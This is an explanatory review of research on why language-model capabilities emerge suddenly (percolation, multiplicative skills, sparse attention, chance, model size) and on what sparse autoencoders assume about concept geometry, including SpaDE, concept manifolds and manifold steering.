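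The simplest form of the theory also gets the absolute timing wrong. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described an entity. That is roughly three pairs per class at each step, so every class should reach 402 links after about 130 steps, but the descriptive score began to rise at around 10,000. If the model had to see a pair four times to learn it, as the researchers assume in their estimate of memorisation, the threshold would come much closer to that, at about 7,000 steps. But repeats of any particular pair become rarer as the number of pairs grows, so the delay would then scale with roughly the 0.85 power of the number of properties, and the theory would no longer give the correct square-root exponent.

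The analogy is loose in other ways too. In it, a long chain of links is as good as a short one, but a transformer with two blocks can perform only a limited number of steps. The researchers also found the size of the largest cluster hard to define inside a network, so they measured substitutes, such as the probability the model gives to valid properties.

### Skills that multiply and skills that stay hidden

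An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because it depends on several others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on simple images built from a few concepts, then asked for combinations that were missing from the training data. Success at combining concepts depended on the product of the individual skills. For example, suppose a model must get an object's shape, colour and size right, and these three skills are independent. If each succeeds 50% of the time, all three succeed together 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 73%. Raising each skill from 0% to 50% therefore adds 12.5 points to the combined score, while raising each from 50% to 90% adds about 60.

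In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked a diffusion model's outputs during training in a space with one axis for each concept. At some point, the path of the outputs turned abruptly. From then on, the researchers could make the model produce a new combination of concepts by changing its activations, although ordinary prompts did not yet elicit it. According to the contribution note, Lubana proposed that the turn marks the emergence of a hidden ability and framed the project around the difference between competence and performance. On this account, a model may acquire an ability well before its test score suddenly rises, and a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts will date the ability too late.

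### Is emergence an artefact of measurement?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used similar arithmetic for a more sceptical argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If an answer has five tokens and the test gives no partial credit, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores about 3%. At 95% per token, it scores 77%, so steady progress on each token can look like a sudden jump. They argued that many apparent cases of emergence disappear under a metric that gives partial credit.

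Lubana and colleagues accept that this can happen but deny that it is the whole explanation. In their experiments the loss on individual tasks, which is a continuous measure, also fell suddenly. They also object to the assumption that the loss on each token falls smoothly along a power law. The average loss over many tokens does, but the loss on individual tokens often does not, as Schaeffer later found with other colleagues. Finally, partial credit can be given for the wrong thing. If the correct answer to 10 + 11 is 21, a metric that averages the errors in the digits gives 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10.

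The falling loss is good evidence for the early transitions, when the model learned the grammar and the rules for verbs. For descriptive properties, the drop in loss on the other tasks is so small that the researchers had to enlarge the plot to show it. Their reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is therefore weakest for this transition, which percolation is meant to explain.

### Learning where to look

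Another explanation concerns how attention heads learn which earlier tokens to give weight to. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed a task in which only one of T input vectors matters for the answer. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector gets a weight of only 1/T. The model has to learn both which vector to attend to and how to use it, and it gets little feedback on either until it has made progress on the other. Learning is therefore slow at first. Small improvements in the output weights strengthen the signal for attention, and better attention then helps the output weights improve, so the loss starts to fall quickly.

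In the simplified model, the length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to T√d. Standard transformers showed the same pattern with different exponents. When the task was to find the value paired with a given key earlier in the context, the plateau's length grew with the 2.25 power of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs made it nearly five times as long. Repeating the relevant key within the context shortened the plateau by up to a factor of four, but too much repetition caused the model to learn shortcuts that failed on data without repeats.

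Percolation and sparse attention can both be involved in a transition. In the 2024 version of the percolation paper, the model's attention first became sparse around the time the model mastered the grammar. Zucchet and colleagues' formula also contains a square root, and in the pairing task they treat vocabulary size as the counterpart of d. A square-root law alone therefore does not show that percolation caused a transition.

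*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (ICLR 2025), by Park, Lubana and colleagues, examines in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from a set of random processes and found that the models moved between four strategies as the amount of training or context varied. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore also occur when one strategy overtakes another.

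### The role of chance

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the Pythia language models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten runs of each size with different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely even among models of the same size.

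In one 410-million-weight model, the probability of the correct number rose from near zero to about 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints, according to the accompanying blog post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026). When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could evidently use the right pattern but had not yet learned to produce it. Park, Okawa and colleagues found something similar in diffusion models.

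Baherwani and colleagues describe this learning as a search. On an artificial task with 16 input bits, where each output depended on a fixed subset of the bits, very small and very large subsets were easier to learn than medium-sized ones. There are more possible medium-sized subsets, with 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 compared with 560 ways to choose 3. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern.

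However, other results suggest that the timing can be quite regular. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple formula based on batch size and context length predicted when induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern, would form. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the timing was at most about 16%. The three runs in each percolation experiment also changed at similar times. Baherwani and colleagues mostly timed success on a single prompt, and that timing may vary more than the timing of a general mechanism's formation. Three runs are also too few to rule out an occasional late one.

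### Why larger models learn more

None of these accounts fully explains why some abilities appear only in larger models. Zucchet and colleagues point out that most reports of emergence in large models plot performance against total computation, which combines model size with training time. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, with Lubana as last author, studied the effect of size directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026).

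They began with a simple network that learns many tasks at once and has room for only N features. They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the greatest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose one task makes up 50% of the data and another 0.25%, and that the importance of each task's jth feature is 1/j². The common task's 14th feature has a utility of 0.5/196, or about 0.00255, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.0025. The network will learn 14 features of the common task before it learns any of the rare one. A small network may never learn the rare task, even with unlimited data and even if it could easily learn that task when trained on it alone.

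Size also affects what a network retains. When the researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task and then presented many examples of it at once, small networks learned something from each burst, but updates for common tasks overwrote it before the next. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so these networks kept what they had learned about the rare task and built on it.

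Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models, with 4 million to 4 billion weights, on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In a model with 20 million weights, the updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the invented task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10. In a model with 1 billion weights, the average was close to zero.

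The researchers present this as one part of the explanation, alongside limits on what small models can represent and how efficiently they use data. They did not test models above 4 billion weights. Their results suggest that adding more examples of a rare skill may be a cheaper way to teach it than training a larger model.

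## What sparse autoencoders assume about how concepts are arranged

Much of the evidence about what training builds or changes inside a model comes from tools that analyze its activations. Linear probes, which researchers used to find old capabilities that survived fine-tuning, can detect only information that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce a long list of features without using labels, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. But an SAE can miss a concept that the model uses, so if a feature disappears after fine-tuning, the mechanism behind it may still be there.

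An SAE is a small network that learns to copy activations through a bottleneck. It encodes an activation x as a list z of feature strengths, then reconstructs the activation from them:

z = g(Wᵀx + b_e)  and  x̂ = Dz + b_d

Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty for using many features at once. The dictionary normally has more features than the activation has dimensions, but only a few are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature matches a concept a person can name, and researchers have found features in language models for the Golden Gate Bridge and for Hebrew script. The design reflects the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model stores each concept as a direction and its intensity as the distance along that direction.

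### What each encoder can isolate

The function g sets most features to zero, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they do this. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed that the choice of g determines which concepts a single feature can pick out. Lubana was one of three joint first authors.

They describe g as a projection. It takes the raw scores v = Wᵀx + b_e and replaces them with the closest list of numbers in an allowed set S:

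g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For a ReLU encoder, S contains every list without negative numbers, so the scores (0.8, 0.4, −1) become (0.8, 0.4, 0). For a TopK encoder, S contains every list with no negative numbers and at most k non-zero numbers. With k = 1, the same scores become (0.8, 0, 0). A JumpReLU encoder sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It is the sum of two functions that are projections after a shift, though it isn't a projection itself.

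A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to just one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others (linear separability). Whether a TopK feature is active depends on the activation's direction from a fixed origin, not its distance, so concepts must lie in different directions to be distinguished. TopK also allows the same number of active features for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways a concept's activations vary).

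For example, suppose activations lie on a line and three concepts occupy the stretches from 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6. A ReLU feature has a single cut-off, so if it fires throughout the middle stretch, it must also fire for one of the other two. TopK has the same problem, because all three concepts lie in the same direction from zero. A feature based on distance from 3.5 can fire for the middle concept alone.

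A ReLU encoder still keeps the information. If one feature activates above 2.5 and another above 4.5, the middle concept is present when only the first is active. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, therefore overstates the problem when it states that a feature will never activate for a concept that breaks the encoder's assumptions. A feature may well activate for that concept, but for others too, so someone who inspects features one at a time will misread it.

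### SpaDE

The researchers designed an encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), to avoid both restrictions. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and scores an input x as −λ‖x − wᵢ‖², so nearer prototypes score higher. SpaDE then applies sparsemax, which replaces the scores with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For example, sparsemax turns (0.8, 0.4, −1) into (0.7, 0.3, 0). The result can have one non-zero entry or many, so a complicated concept can use more features than a simple one.

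In the example, suppose the prototypes are at 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 and λ = 1. Two neighbouring features are both active only where the squared distances from the input x to their prototypes differ by less than 1/λ. For the first two, the difference is (x − 1.5)² − (x − 3.5)² = 4x − 10, which lies between −1 and 1 when x is between 2.25 and 2.75. By symmetry, the middle feature is active from 2.25 to 4.75, which covers its own concept and neither of the others. With λ = 0.1, it would still be active at 1.5, in the middle of the first concept. SpaDE learns λ during training.

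### Four experiments

The first experiment used six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. They were 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distances of 1 and 3. The outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others. The researchers scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature fires for every example of a concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. A half-plane containing an inner cluster and only one outer cluster would score 0.67, so training didn't find the best feature these encoders allow. TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters. SpaDE scored 1 on both but split one concept into two groups. Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can produce overly specialised features.

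TopK had the lowest reconstruction error in this experiment when it could use many features. It did this by using two features as coordinate axes, which describe every point accurately but identify no concept. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features, and that comparison would have favoured TopK here.

The second experiment tested the encoders on five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster that meant k = 8, the next value tested after 4. The other encoders adjusted the number of active features to the cluster, and with one setting SpaDE matched the true dimensions almost exactly. TopK's dependence on dimension matters when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning,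 because safety fine-tuning left the activations for unsafe requests varying mostly along a single direction. A TopK SAE might describe such inputs better after fine-tuning than before, even if the model's capability had not changed.

The other two experiments used trained networks. In a small transformer trained on a formal grammar of English, the best SpaDE features identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower. This was a fairly demanding test for SpaDE, since the researchers reused its settings from the artificial clusters but reported the best results from a range of settings for the other encoders. They also trained SAEs with 200 features on the activations of DINOv2, a large image model, for photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the most specific features for every class and a perfect score on four. However, these SAEs had far fewer features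 than the 768 dimensions of the activations, whereas SAEs for language models are usually much larger.

All four experiments used concepts that exclude each other, such as the classes of photographs. An activation in a language model usually reflects many concepts at once, such as a sentence's topic, language and tone. Distance from a prototype depends on all of them, so a change of tone could switch off a feature for the topic. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only exclusive concepts and don't present SpaDE as the best SAE in general. They also don't compare how much computation SpaDE and other encoders need.

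A later comparison supports their caution. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. With raw activations, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one 68% of the time. The best of eight SAEs raised this to about 75%, but it was a gated SAE, an older design that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The ranking is only a rough guide, because detecting illegal moves is a different task from isolating concepts, and five of the eight SAEs came from earlier research that had scaled the activations differently.

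### Causes, stability, hierarchy and time

Even a feature that tracks a concept perfectly may have no effect on what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), with Lubana as joint first author, trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned formal languages. In a language of arithmetic expressions, they found a feature that fired exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish. They fixed this feature at zero, its maximum and minus its maximum as the model wrote. In all four examples they show, the model still wrote the correct number of expressions, which ranged from one to eight. Changing a feature for adjectives had no visible effect either. The model may store the same information in several features, in which case changing one would do little.

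The results also depended heavily on technical settings such as normalisation. When Menon and colleagues replaced the arithmetic model's activations with a TopK SAE's reconstructions, an average of 99.9% of the model's outputs were valid if they normalised nothing, but none were valid if they normalised both inputs and reconstructions. To address the lack of causal effects, they added a training term that uses the relations between tokens in the same sequence. They report that it often produced features that affected the output, but describe it as a proof of concept.

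A second problem is that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn quite different features. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel, Lubana and others proposed in 2025, require each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the dictionary close to the data and limits how much the results of different training runs can differ. The penalty in SpaDE has a similar purpose and pulls active prototypes towards the data.

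Lubana worked with Valérie Costa and others on matching-pursuit SAEs, which handle concepts arranged in a hierarchy. A standard encoder scores all features at once, but a matching-pursuit encoder picks the best match, subtracts its contribution and searches again in what is left. After it subtracts "animal", for instance, "dog" may be easier to detect in the remainder.

Standard SAEs also treat each token separately, although a text's subject usually stays the same for many sentences. *Priors in Time* (2025), with Lubana as first author, introduced temporal SAEs. According to Cao and colleagues, these SAEs separate slowly changing concepts from fast-changing ones by splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a remainder that carries new information.

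### Curved structures

These designs still build activations out of straight directions, but some concepts lie along curves. In language models, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call smooth curves and surfaces manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), with Lubana as a joint senior author, studied how SAEs handle them.

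Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the whole shape and act as its coordinates, which the paper calls capture. In the opposite case, which it calls shattering, each feature covers its own small patch and hardly any two fire together. Dilution is a mixture in which many partly redundant features overlap. On artificial data containing 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, capture was best when the SAE used about four features at a time and worse with fewer or more.

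The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a shape well took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. Some excess is unavoidable because SAE features can be added but not subtracted, so a circle centred on the origin, which fits in two dimensions, needs at least three features. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others fired on years in a particular decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), a post about the same research, gives temperature as an example, with one feature responding to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at the other.

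Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several complaints about SAEs. Different training runs may divide the same curve into different, equally valid patches. Strengthening a single feature may push an activation off the curve, and a label based on one patch may fail to describe the whole concept. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for dilution doesn't show how much dilution contributes to each problem.

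To recover whole shapes, the researchers group features by when they fire. They use the Ising model from physics, in which sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. A strong value of either sign suggests both features belong to the same shape, since features covering opposite sides of a loop should rarely fire together. Grouping features by Jᵢⱼ worked better than grouping them by similar direction, although the comparison involved only three features for each of three known shapes. The method also found a shape nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers call the method a workaround because features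 that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

### Steering along a curve

A curve in the activations might be a by-product that the model never uses. Researchers can test this by steering the model, or changing its activations while it runs, and observing the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, which also has Lubana as a joint senior author, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gave the possible answers. The table shows how closely distances between activations correlated with distances along the second curve.

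| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect figures for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because distances along two curves will agree, whatever their shapes, if both curves run through the same values in the same order at fairly even spacing.

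The researchers also ran a stronger, causal test, in which they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path between two answers, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through neighbouring values, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. If the weekdays formed an even circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, and the model's activations don't normally lie there.

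A curve fitted through real activations is bound to stay closer to them than a straight line, so its more natural outputs are partly expected. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the output along its natural curve. The activations they found followed the bend of the activation curve, which is good evidence that the shape matters for these tasks. But each of the four concepts has a simple, known order, and the researchers had to supply labelled examples of it.

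*Belief Dynamics* (2025), by Eric Bigelow, Lubana and others, treats prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same internal belief about which concept applies. Examples in a prompt add evidence for a concept, while steering changes the probability the model assigns to it before that evidence. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale, so a little more of either can suddenly change the model's behaviour.

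### Lubana's aims at Goodfire and the case for SAEs

In May 2026, Lubana and six colleagues set out a broader programme in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*. They want methods that find the geometric structures in a model and explain the computations that use them. They argue that developers who fully understood both could predict when a model will fail, debug and audit it, and reshape its training. They also hope to extract scientific knowledge from models. The essay is on the company's website but names its writers, so it is better evidence of Lubana's own aims than an unsigned company statement.

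Its main demonstration uses a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the model's activations along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly over the hills, while moving them along a straight line produced garbled images or made the car jump. The car's position is a single number in a simple simulated world, so this task is much easier than auditing a large language model.

Bhalla and colleagues don't propose abandoning SAEs, which they value for breaking a model down into features at scale without labels, whereas manifold steering starts from a concept that someone has already named. They argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, even if that geometry is scattered across its features. They also note that researchers have used SAEs to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. Their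 own search for unknown shapes begins with SAE features. They say they don't know whether activations form manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

Cao and colleagues recount a study by Keyon Vafa and others that gives reason for caution about inferring a model's picture of the world from its activations. The study examined a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the model could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. Replacing even a small share of the moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. A model can therefore contain an accurate, readable representation of the board and still fail to use it consistently, so geometric findings need causal tests across many inputs.
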